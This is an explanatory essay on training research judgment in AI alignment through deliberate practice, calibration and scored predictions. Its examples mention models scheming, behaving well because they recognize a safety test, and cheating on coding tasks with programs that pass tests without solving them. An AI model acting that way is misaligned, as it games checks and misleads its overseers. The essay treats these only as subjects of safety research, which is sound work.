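# Deliberate practice for developing research judgment in AI alignment

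## What research judgment is and why it is slow to learn

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to check whether they do. Researchers train small models with deliberate flaws to study those flaws, look inside models for signs of deception, write tests for dangerous conduct, and reason on paper about systems that nobody has built yet. Very little of this work comes with instructions, so a researcher has to decide which problem to spend the next year on, which experiment would settle a doubt with the fewest resources, whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up. Research judgment, which researchers more often call research taste, is skill at making such decisions when no rule gives the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, that some proposals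 are far more important or tractable than others, and that a poor first choice can waste a great deal of time.

### Definitions

Writers disagree about how much of research "taste" covers. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), uses the word narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) to mean the ability to choose good problems. In this sense, taste matters at the start of a project, and the rest depends on other skills.

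Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, uses "research taste" to cover every open-ended decision in a project. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these, but deciding whether to chase an anomaly takes the same ability. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), an early attempt to measure taste in language models, uses this broader definition. Nanda also includes explicit reasoning from knowledge of the field, whereas the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish, defines taste as an intuition.

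A third definition counts interpreting results as a separate part of taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) lists it alongside picking interesting problems and designing experiments, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a similar list. This differs little from Nanda's definition, since an ambiguous result also calls for an open-ended decision. But listing interpretation separately is useful, because a researcher can choose a good problem, run the right experiment and then read far too much into the outcome.

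The broad sense of "taste" is more useful to anyone who wants to practice, because the parts of taste differ greatly in how soon a researcher learns whether a decision was right.

### Tactical and strategic judgment

Tactical judgment is deciding which experiment to run next or how to interpret a result, and feedback on it comes within hours or days. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The researcher notices that the test file is called "scheming_test.py" and wonders whether the model is reacting to the name. She can rename the file, rerun the test, and have an answer by the next day.

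Strategic judgment is about which problem or direction to pursue, and feedback on it takes months or years. The same researcher might ask whether to spend the next year building tests of this kind, given that more capable models may recognize any test as a test.

Someone who is good at designing experiments may not be good at choosing problems. Mahajan and colleagues list this as an open question, and the available evidence comes from AI models rather than people. Sherburn isolated the tactical part by fixing the research problem and letting a model design the experiments while a separate coding agent carried them out. Models were scored on efficiency, so one that matched a human expert with half the experimental computing was counted as having twice the taste. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Hall and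 Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models in political economy and found that the newest ones designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. People may be different, but a researcher who has become quick and accurate about experiments should not assume that their choice of problems has improved as well.

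### The shortage of feedback

Olah argues that taste is hard to learn because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their choice of problems only a few times a year. Even that feedback is hard to interpret, since a project can fail because of bad code or bad luck as well as a bad idea. Olah also estimates that a researcher who takes brainstorming seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, and they get no feedback on the rest. Psychologists tie skilled intuition to prompt and reliable feedback, but feedback on the choice of research problems is slow and unreliable.

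Olah's answer is to accept worse feedback in order to get more of it. A researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones on which they still disagree after reflection. The ratings are proxy feedback, which stands in for the real outcome and takes little time or effort to get. Olah concedes that this is generally worse than carrying out the idea, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it. Olah also suggests that when somebody else publishes an idea the researcher once had, the researcher compare the results with what he or she expected. This provides feedback from real outcomes without the work of carrying out the idea.

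Nanda compares the problem to training a neural network on too little data, and proposes two remedies. The first is to get more data by asking mentors, reading papers to see what worked (a skewed sample, since failures tend to go unpublished), and preferring early projects that give partial results quickly. The second is to learn more from each data point. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the researcher predicts the answer and the reasons for it. Before running an experiment, the researcher writes down the expected result, and afterwards works out what the prediction missed. Olah and Nanda both argue from their own experience as researchers and mentors, and Olah presents the exercises as a rough note by someone who is "hardly an expert."

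### What cheap ratings are worth

An idealized calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a researcher wants to learn whether ideas with some feature, such as a first experiment that needs few resources, tend to succeed. Let ρ be the feature's correlation with true success, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After *m* finished projects, the evidence for the link is about √*m* × ρ standard errors if ρ is small.

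Now replace the finished projects with ratings. The ratings correlate *r* with true success, and their errors have nothing to do with one another or with the feature. The feature then correlates only *r* × ρ with the ratings, so *n* ratings supply evidence of about √*n* × *r* × ρ. Setting the two amounts equal gives:

*m* = *n* × *r*²

At *r* = 0.3, therefore, 100 ratings are worth about 9 finished projects (100 × 0.09). Someone who finishes three projects a year would need three years to complete nine. A mentor who could rate ten ideas an hour would provide the 100 ratings in ten hours.

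That is a strong case for Olah's approach, with two reservations. First, Olah gives no figure for how well a mentor's ratings track results, and the information in the ratings falls with the square of that correlation. At *r* = 0.1, the same 100 ratings are only as informative as a single project. Second, even nine projects provide little evidence. If ρ is 0.2, nine projects or 100 ratings yield evidence of 0.6 standard errors, well short of the two that researchers commonly ask for.

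The larger worry is that errors may not be independent. Suppose the feature makes no difference to success, but every mentor in the researcher's circle likes it, so it correlates 0.2 with their ratings. After 100 ratings, the researcher has evidence of √100 × 0.2 = 2 standard errors for the false rule that the feature predicts success. After 400 ratings it is 4, so more feedback only strengthens the mistaken belief.

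Asking more people to rate a single idea also reduces error only up to a point. Suppose each rater makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and all raters share an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of *n* ratings then has an error variance of 1 + 4/*n*. Going from one rater to 100 cuts the typical error from 2.2 points to just over 1, and adding more raters can't bring it below 1.

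*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, and all rest on the same assumption about how models behave. A reader who counts them as ten independent findings will conclude that the risk is low, but if the assumption is wrong, all ten may fail. Olah sees a similar danger in taste, which researchers largely pick up from collaborators and advisors, and suggests stating the strongest version of a rival school's view. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy went further, replying to Olah that most of the errors in his own research came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

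### Why alignment is harder than most fields

In most sciences, results eventually expose errors that many researchers share. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. Some questions in alignment cannot yet be tested by experiment because they concern systems that do not exist.

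Waiting for the systems to arrive is not a safe alternative. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient provides direct feedback but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what it does in a body. Research on capabilities, which aims to make AI systems more able, has workable options in between, since even a vague question such as whether a research idea is good can eventually be judged by benchmark scores. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence and learn from the catastrophe. According to Bowkis and colleagues, they must instead infer how a deployed model would act from stand-ins such as behavioral tests, signals from inside the model, and trials on weaker systems. Researchers also need judgment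 to decide how far to trust these stand-ins.

This does not hold for the whole field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) separates empirical alignment research, much of which looks like normal science, from conceptual research. Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, while evaluating conceptual work relies heavily on people just thinking about it. A researcher can therefore practice on questions about today's models, which can be answered, but it is much harder to check whether the skill carries over to questions about later systems.

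### Validity, agreement and calibration

When outcomes are missing, people usually rely on the opinions of other experts instead. This makes it easy to confuse validity with agreement. Validity is how closely a judgment or score matches what turns out to be true or useful. Agreement is how often judges give the same answer, which can still be wrong.

To measure agreement among safety researchers, Baig and colleagues had ten of them, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 research proposals written by a language model. The researchers initially agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, which is about chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised judgment, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons.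 Across all revised judgments, agreement with outside researchers was 49%, so discussion alone did not help.

Baig and colleagues compared researchers with one another, not with results, so none of these numbers measures validity. But low agreement does limit how high validity can be. If one proposal in each pair really is better, then when two judges disagree, exactly one is right. Judges who agree 53% of the time must therefore be correct between 23.5% and 76.5% of the time on average. At 68% agreement, the range widens to between 16% and 84%.

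The problem remains even when the outcome is measurable. Mahajan and colleagues scored taste by predictions of how fast a paper gathers citations. They call this metric flawed because it may reflect the authors' prestige or access to computing power.

If a well-calibrated researcher gives each of many experiments a 70% chance of working, about 70% of them will work. Calibration is useful, but it is only part of research judgment. Someone who always quoted the base rate, meaning how often experiments of that kind work, would be well calibrated but couldn't help anyone choose between two of them.

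### Four steps

Exercises for training judgment look quite different, but in all of them the researcher commits to a judgment, gets an answer, compares the two, and revises.

In the mentor exercise, the researcher commits by scoring every idea and writing down the reasons before the mentor sees the list. Without a record, people who know a result tend to believe that they would have predicted it (hindsight bias). Advice also sways people more than they might expect. In the randomized trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly set to favor. An analyst who had written down a choice beforehand could at least have seen afterwards that the agent had changed it.

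Researchers can check their judgments against an experiment, a mentor, the results section of a paper or the later history of a field. The source limits what they can learn. For example, practicing against a mentor's scores teaches a researcher to predict the mentor, which is useful only as far as the mentor is right.

Comparing judgments means finding out why they differ as well as by how much. When Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements in their study, 23% came from different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which calls for more careful reading rather than a change in taste.

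Revising means changing the rule behind the judgment, and changing it more when the answer is more reliable. Suppose a researcher scored an idea 8 because it was novel, but the mentor scored it 3 because an obvious confound would make any result impossible to interpret. The researcher might start checking for confounds before giving credit for novelty, and score the next ten ideas that way before showing them to the mentor.

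## Whether judgment can be trained by practice

Committing to a judgment, getting an answer, comparing the two and revising is close to what psychologists call deliberate practice. They have studied it mostly in musicians, chess players and athletes, who get feedback within the hour, such as a wrong note or a lost game. Whether it works for research judgment depends on how closely research resembles those activities. A smaller group of experiments is more directly relevant because the participants practiced judgment itself.

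### What deliberate practice requires

Years of experience do not reliably bring people to their best performance. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, cite typesetters with about ten years' experience whose performance still rose by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once a bonus system rewarded it. Morse code operators also stopped improving for long periods, and improved again only by reorganizing how they worked. The researchers concluded that people need activities designed for improvement in order to improve. Using a music academy as their model, they defined deliberate practice as the exercises a teacher designs for a student to work on between lessons.

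Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, list four requirements for deliberate practice. A qualified teacher identifies what the individual student could improve next and knows exercises that achieve it. The student can picture the goal, such as how a musical passage should sound. Each attempt gives immediate feedback, so the student notices the difference between the goal and the result. The student can then try again, with corrections, as often as necessary.

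Learning to choose research problems does not fully meet any of the conditions for deliberate practice. Unlike a violin teacher, who knows how the sonata goes, a research mentor does not know which of two untried projects will succeed. The researcher can't repeat the choice either, because the second time they would already know how the project went. Feedback takes months. Alignment also lacks exercises with a long record of success, like those music teachers have been refining for centuries.

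Some exercises provide the quick feedback and repetition that research often lacks. For example, a researcher can read a paper's methods, predict the results, check the prediction immediately, and try again with another paper. In Ericsson's later terminology, this is purposeful practice, which has clear goals and feedback but no teacher with established methods. Doing research and hoping to get better at it is naive practice.

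### How well hours of practice predict performance

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies, covering 11,135 people, that compared accumulated practice with performance. About 12% of the variance in performance was associated with differences in practice, though the figure varied greatly by field. A *Corrigendum* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2018) amended the analysis. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised total as 14%, with the figure for each field changing by about two percentage points at most.

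| Field | Effect sizes | Variance explained (2014) | Variance explained (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | under 1% | 1% |

Percentages of variance are hard to interpret, but they can be converted into the probability that, of two people picked at random, the one who has practiced more also performs better. If practice and performance both follow a bell curve, the 2014 correlations imply a probability of 67% for games (correlation 0.51), 57% for education (0.21) and 52% for the professions (0.05). It would be 50% if practice and performance were unrelated.

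The last row of the table shows a weak correlation for professions, which include research, but that estimate rests on seven effect sizes from 321 people. The p-value of 0.62 that Macnamara and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of roughly −0.15 to 0.25. That range includes both a small negative relationship and one slightly stronger than in education, so we can conclude little from the data about professions in general and nothing about research in particular.

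Predictability may be more informative. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The team had expected this pattern because earlier work had found that training has a larger effect when the task is predictable. Choosing a research direction surely belongs at the unpredictable end.

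The results also depended on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past practice, 12% when they used questionnaires, and only 5% when people or computers logged the practice as it happened. Successful performers may overestimate how much they practiced, although the studies that used logs may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

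Ericsson and Harwell rejected the whole analysis because, in their view, Macnamara and colleagues had counted many activities that are not deliberate practice, including nursing lectures, team training and watching one's sport on television. They kept only the 14 effect sizes for practice that people did alone or under individual supervision, and that aimed at a skill that can be measured reproducibly. The correlation rose to 0.54, meaning that practice explained 29% of the variance.

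They then corrected for measurement error, since people misremember their hours and have good and bad days. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Ericsson and Harwell assumed reliabilities of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.54 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78, and 0.78² = 61%

Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson earlier put the reliability of practice reports between 0.7 and 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the share falls to 46%. They also show that Ericsson had been inconsistent about whether deliberate practice needs a teacher, and had dismissed studies he once cited as support.

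For research judgment, the choice between 46% and 61% matters less than which fields the 14 effect sizes cover. Five came from games, five from sports, three from music, one from a spelling competition, and none from a profession. The correlation was 0.56 for practice guided by a coach or teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for people who have to practice without a teacher.

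The violin study that started the debate has held up only in part. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated it with three groups of 13 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. In the original, the best violinists had practiced alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good ones for 5,301 and the least accomplished for 3,420. In Cleveland the averages were 8,224, 9,844 and 4,558. The best had practiced less on average than the good, though that difference could easily be chance. The link between group and hours was about half as strong as in the original, at 26% of the variance compared with 48%. Both samples are small, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the original paper's claim that nobody could catch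 up with the best without matching their practice.

### What the hours leave out

Suppose every 100 hours of some exercise raises a researcher's score on a test of judgment by 5 points. Ana starts at 80 and practices for 100 hours, Ben starts at 60 and practices for 300, and Chloe starts at 40 and practices for 500. They finish at 85, 75 and 65. Those who practiced more have lower final scores, even though the exercise worked equally well for everyone.

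Comparing people by their hours of practice can also overstate the effect of practice. In objecting to Ericsson's theory, the psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out that people tend to give up what they do badly, so those with the most hours may be those who had the most ability to begin with. Hambrick and colleagues, among the theory's sharpest critics, accept that training can produce enormous gains within one person. They cite a college student who could repeat 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. They dispute the claim that practice accounts for most of the differences between people. A researcher deciding whether to spend Friday afternoons on an exercise needs to know instead how much he or she would improve. Only an experiment that gives the exercise to some people and withholds it from others can answer that well.

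Selection makes the correlations even harder to apply. In another analysis that Hambrick and colleagues describe, practice explained only 1% of the differences in performance among elite athletes, partly because elite athletes resemble one another, which leaves less variation to explain. The same would hold for researchers who have all passed through competitive fellowships.

Total hours also combine activities with very different effects. Ericsson and Harwell describe older expert pianists who had practiced alone for nearly 58,000 hours on average but played no better than young experts who had averaged about 18,000. Much of the older pianists' later practice had only maintained their skill. In a small study of pianists' sight reading, hours spent accompanying other musicians predicted the skill well (a correlation of 0.63), while hours spent training as a soloist had a weaker correlation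 (0.32) that could have been due to chance. Soccer referees are perhaps the closest case to research, since their work consists of judgments. The researchers who studied them remarked that most of the referees' practice had little to do with making accurate calls.

A researcher who spends fifty hours a week writing code, reading and attending meetings may make only a few real decisions about what to do next, and may check none of them against a prediction.

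### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views of expert intuition before they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions without comparing options because they recognized the situation and knew what to do. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but his feeling of insight persisted. After several years of discussion, the two found that they agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition.

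If intuition is recognition, practice can train it only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though they could not describe the signs they were using until structured interviews drew them out. Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, the price would already reflect it, so no amount of practice would help.

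An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but recognizing favorable bets is a skill that improves with practice and wins money over time. Research could be similar, so the fact that good projects often fail does not prove that choosing them is guesswork.

Kahneman and Klein agree that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that comes from a crude shortcut. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so people can be very confident in a wrong judgment when several weak pieces of evidence repeat one another. Kahneman and Klein recommend ignoring how sure someone feels and asking whether the environment is regular and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities.

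Practice may train judgment on some tasks within a job but not on others, a pattern called fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting fraud. Kahneman points to professionals who get ample feedback on short-term judgments, become confident, and carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is delayed, sparse and ambiguous.

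Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment wicked when it leads people to learn false intuitions. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and people who pay attention will learn the right lessons.

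### Which alignment judgments meet the conditions

Practice can often train tactical judgments because the cues recur and feedback comes quickly. Suppose an interpretability researcher trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect lies, and it reaches 99% accuracy on the first try. Experience suggests that the true and false statements in her data probably differ in some trivial way, such as length. She can match the lengths, retrain the classifier, and find out by the evening whether length explained the result. Warning signs like this recur across projects. Another is an effect that appears in only one of five training runs. A researcher who runs two informative experiments a week sees about a hundred outcomes a year.

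Even so, her own habits can make this environment wicked. If she investigates every surprising result but accepts the expected ones, she will miss bugs that confirm her views, and her predictions will look more accurate than they are. Checking a random sample of the expected results would correct for this.

In some alignment experiments, fast feedback trains a researcher to predict test scores but gives her no feedback on the question that motivated the test. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a safety test, for example, a researcher who predicted good behavior sees her prediction confirmed within the hour and grows more confident. Cues learned from older models can also become unreliable with new generations. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters whose previous fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

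The case for training strategic judgment by practice is much weaker. It is unclear how reliably the available cues predict outcomes. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as close to hopeless, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The fate of a research direction may be easier to predict than that of a government, but it also depends on distant events, including what kinds of AI systems companies build. Even if the cues are valid, researchers get few chances to learn from them. At three projects a year, a researcher would need more than thirty years to see a hundred outcomes, and the field will have changed several times by then.

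The feedback that does arrive is often of the wicked kind. Rejected ideas produce no feedback, so someone who turns down nine good ideas and picks a tenth that succeeds will remember a success. A lab director who believes in one direction may give it the best engineers and the most computing power, and when it produces the most papers, take this as proof of good taste. The physician on the typhoid ward also mistook an outcome he had helped cause for proof of his judgment.

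Fractionated expertise, which means being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, is therefore a danger for senior researchers and the people around them. Junior colleagues who watch someone diagnose a failed run in minutes may also be too quick to defer to that person on strategy.

One way to get faster feedback on a strategic judgment is to break it into questions that can be answered sooner. It may take five years to find out whether a research direction is promising. In the meantime, a researcher can predict whether the method will still work on a model ten times larger by June, and check the answer within six months. A negative answer would count against the direction.

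Another is to apply one's own criteria more consistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Lewis Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model used only information its clinician also had, but it applied the same weights every time. Such a model can be built from a record of past judgments without knowing whether they were right, which makes the idea attractive where outcomes are rare. A researcher could score every proposal on importance, tractability and the resources needed for a first test, combine the scores with fixed weights, and justify any departure from the result. This removes inconsistency, but it will not help if the criteria are unrelated to success.

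### Experiments that trained judgment directly

The best evidence that practice or instruction can improve judgment comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015 the Good Judgment Project, a university-based team, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its volunteers gave probabilities for 100 to 150 political and economic questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or training of no more than an hour, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

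The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Trained forecasters beat the control group in all four years. In the first year, a group trained in probabilistic reasoning beat the control group by 10%, and a group trained to work through scenarios beat it by 11%. The gains in later years were 12%, 6% and 7%. These differences are roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of forecasters' scores, so a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 58% to 66% of the time.

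That is a good result for an hour of training, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than any correlation with hours of practice. But the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, and this cutoff may have removed different kinds of volunteers from each group. The volunteers were also unusually well educated. About two-thirds of those in the later years had done graduate study, although in this respect they resemble alignment researchers.

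The same tournaments provide weaker evidence that practice alone improves judgment. Volunteers who had forecast in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In the first three years, forecasters who made more forecasts on each question were more accurate, which the project's researchers interpreted as a benefit of focused practice. But forecasters who return to a question also have more recent news, so their accuracy could rise without any gain in skill.

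Comparison with similar past events was the principle in the training most clearly linked to accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters recorded which principles they used for each forecast, and the forecasts based on such comparisons scored better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the volunteers chose when to use each principle. Still, the principle is easy to apply. Before predicting that a new detection method will work on a larger model, a researcher can list the last ten methods that people tried to scale up and count how many still worked.

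Studies of calibration training test practice with feedback more directly. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. After each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, they received detailed feedback on how well their probabilities matched their results. Their calibration improved a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

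Such sudden improvement suggests that people learned a simple correction. Someone who says "90%" for a set of answers and is right on 70% of them gets an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If they just learn to say "70%" whenever something feels like 90%, the score falls to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. That is a 16% improvement, larger than any in the forecasting tournaments, even though the person has become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

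Calibration training can improve only part of research judgment. A researcher who lowers every estimate by the same rule will plan better, because she will stop promising results she is unlikely to get and will keep a second experiment ready, but her ranking of the experiments will stay the same. To choose better experiments, she has to learn which features distinguish the ones that work, which requires examining individual errors as well as the overall match between her estimates and the results.

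The form of the feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling them only how events turned out had very little effect, but showing them how their probabilities compared with actual frequencies improved their calibration, again in a single step. Researchers automatically learn whether an experiment worked, which is the less useful kind of feedback. They get the more useful kind only if they record their probabilities and later compare them with the outcomes. A researcher making two predictions a week would need almost two years to reach the 200 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants made in one session.

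Shorter programs have produced smaller gains. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, followed 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The study estimated this effect by matching similar students after the fact, which is weaker evidence than the random assignment in the Good Judgment Project.

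None of these experiments tested whether training improved people's research decisions, and the results on transfer to tasks closer to the training are mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks of judging probabilities, and none on two others. An alignment researcher who becomes well calibrated on trivia questions may therefore still be overconfident about experiments. It is safer to use trivia for a session or two, to learn what 70% confidence feels like, and then to practice by predicting the results of one's own experiments.

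## Predicting experimental results and scoring the predictions

Researchers can practice on their own experiments by writing down a forecast before each run and scoring it afterwards. This takes a few minutes. The harder parts are wording the forecast so that the result will clearly show whether it was right, and working out what to learn when it was wrong.

### The procedure

Suppose a language model cheats on 30% of coding tasks by writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. A researcher plans to train it further on 200 examples of honest work and wants to predict whether it will cheat less.

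1. She states a measurable event with a threshold: "Averaged over three training runs, the model will cheat on fewer than 20% of 400 new tasks."
2. She gives a probability, here 65%.
3. She writes down her reason. The model solves most of these tasks honestly when told to, so she thinks the examples only have to change a habit.
4. She writes down what would change her mind. If she is right about the habit, cheating should also fall on kinds of task that the examples leave out. If it falls only on similar tasks, the model has probably memorized the examples.
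5. She saves the forecast with the date, runs the experiment and scores the forecast.
6. If the result surprises her, she decides whether the cause was a wrong model of the system, a bug, noise or a badly worded question.

The fourth step makes it harder to explain away a wrong prediction. A commenter on TurnTrout's *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, a 2023 questionnaire about a maze-solving network, urged the team to write down what they would expect if an assumption held and what they would expect if it failed. The commenter argued that someone who knows only that a prediction was wrong can still keep whichever assumptions they are most attached to.

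The probability in step 2 is for the result she will actually observe, so it has to allow for her own mistakes. Another reader of the questionnaire would have given one prediction about the network 70%, but lowered it to 60% in case the team made a mistake in the measurement.

Only the first kind of error should change her beliefs about the AI model, so she should start by ruling out the others. She can reread the forecast to check whether "cheat" had two meanings. If the three runs gave cheating rates of 14%, 19% and 30%, their average of 21% is above the threshold, but the average of another three runs could easily fall below it. To look for a bug, she can read 30 transcripts and compare her labels with those from the program that detects cheating. If none of these checks explains the surprise, her idea about habits is probably wrong. She should run the same checks on a sample of the forecasts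 that came true.

People can see a prediction fail and still not revise their confidence. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning and cope* describes an exercise in which three junior alignment researchers each made a plan, gave it about a 70% chance of working and saw it fail. Each did this three times, and only one lowered his estimate, to 60%. If the estimates had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of all nine plans failing would have been less than 1 in 30,000. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, but the researchers clearly learned little about their own confidence from the first two failures.

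Writing down a reason for a forecast may not make it more accurate. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' forecasts of machine-learning experiments, with and without an explanation of why the planned change should matter. The explanation was a card with six fields: the direction of the effect, its size, an intermediate measurement to watch, the conditions under which the change should help, a result that would count against the explanation, and a counterfactual. In 72 experiments on predicting how molecules behave in laboratory assays, the card brought two forecasts of the same result 64.5% closer together, but their average error barely changed, from 0.0206 to 0.0204. A card from a different run of the experiment worked about as well. In a separate test, error fell when the team supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct.

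People may respond differently from language models, but a convincing explanation may also make a human forecaster more consistent without making her more accurate. Her written reason is useful mainly after the result, when she needs to work out which assumption failed.

### Hindsight bias

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias, the feeling of having known it all along. In one experiment, described in the essay *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and gave probabilities for four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups each heard that a different outcome had happened, and a fifth group heard nothing.

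Students who had heard an outcome thought it had been more likely than students who hadn't, whether or not it had really happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In further experiments, Fischhoff found that people overestimated how much they would have known without the answer, and how much others had known.

Learning a result changes which facts seem to matter, and this is a particular problem for a researcher. After a surprising result, she may remember having been fairly confident of it and feel that the evidence pointed that way all along. She then has no reason to ask why she had given that evidence so little weight.

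Attempts to replicate the original study have had mixed results. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Later experiments suggest that the bias is real but depends on what researchers ask. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Those who answered in hindsight first lowered their estimates by about 10 points when then asked to answer as if in foresight, so people can set aside some of what they know. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people remembered their own expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, even though they rated the outcome as less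 foreseeable than before.

A dated record keeps researchers from misremembering what they predicted. Some researchers also make the record hard to alter. *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026) and *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), two machine learning papers, put their predictions under version control, which keeps a history of every change to a file. For *Natural Ungrokking*, the researchers also trained three replication runs and left the results unviewed so that they could test later predictions against them.

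### The Brier and logarithmic scores

On the Brier scale, a single forecast *q* costs (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it does not. The logarithmic penalty is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Lower is better for both. Here are five forecasts with their results:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
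| 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| **Average** | | **0.198** | **0.56** |

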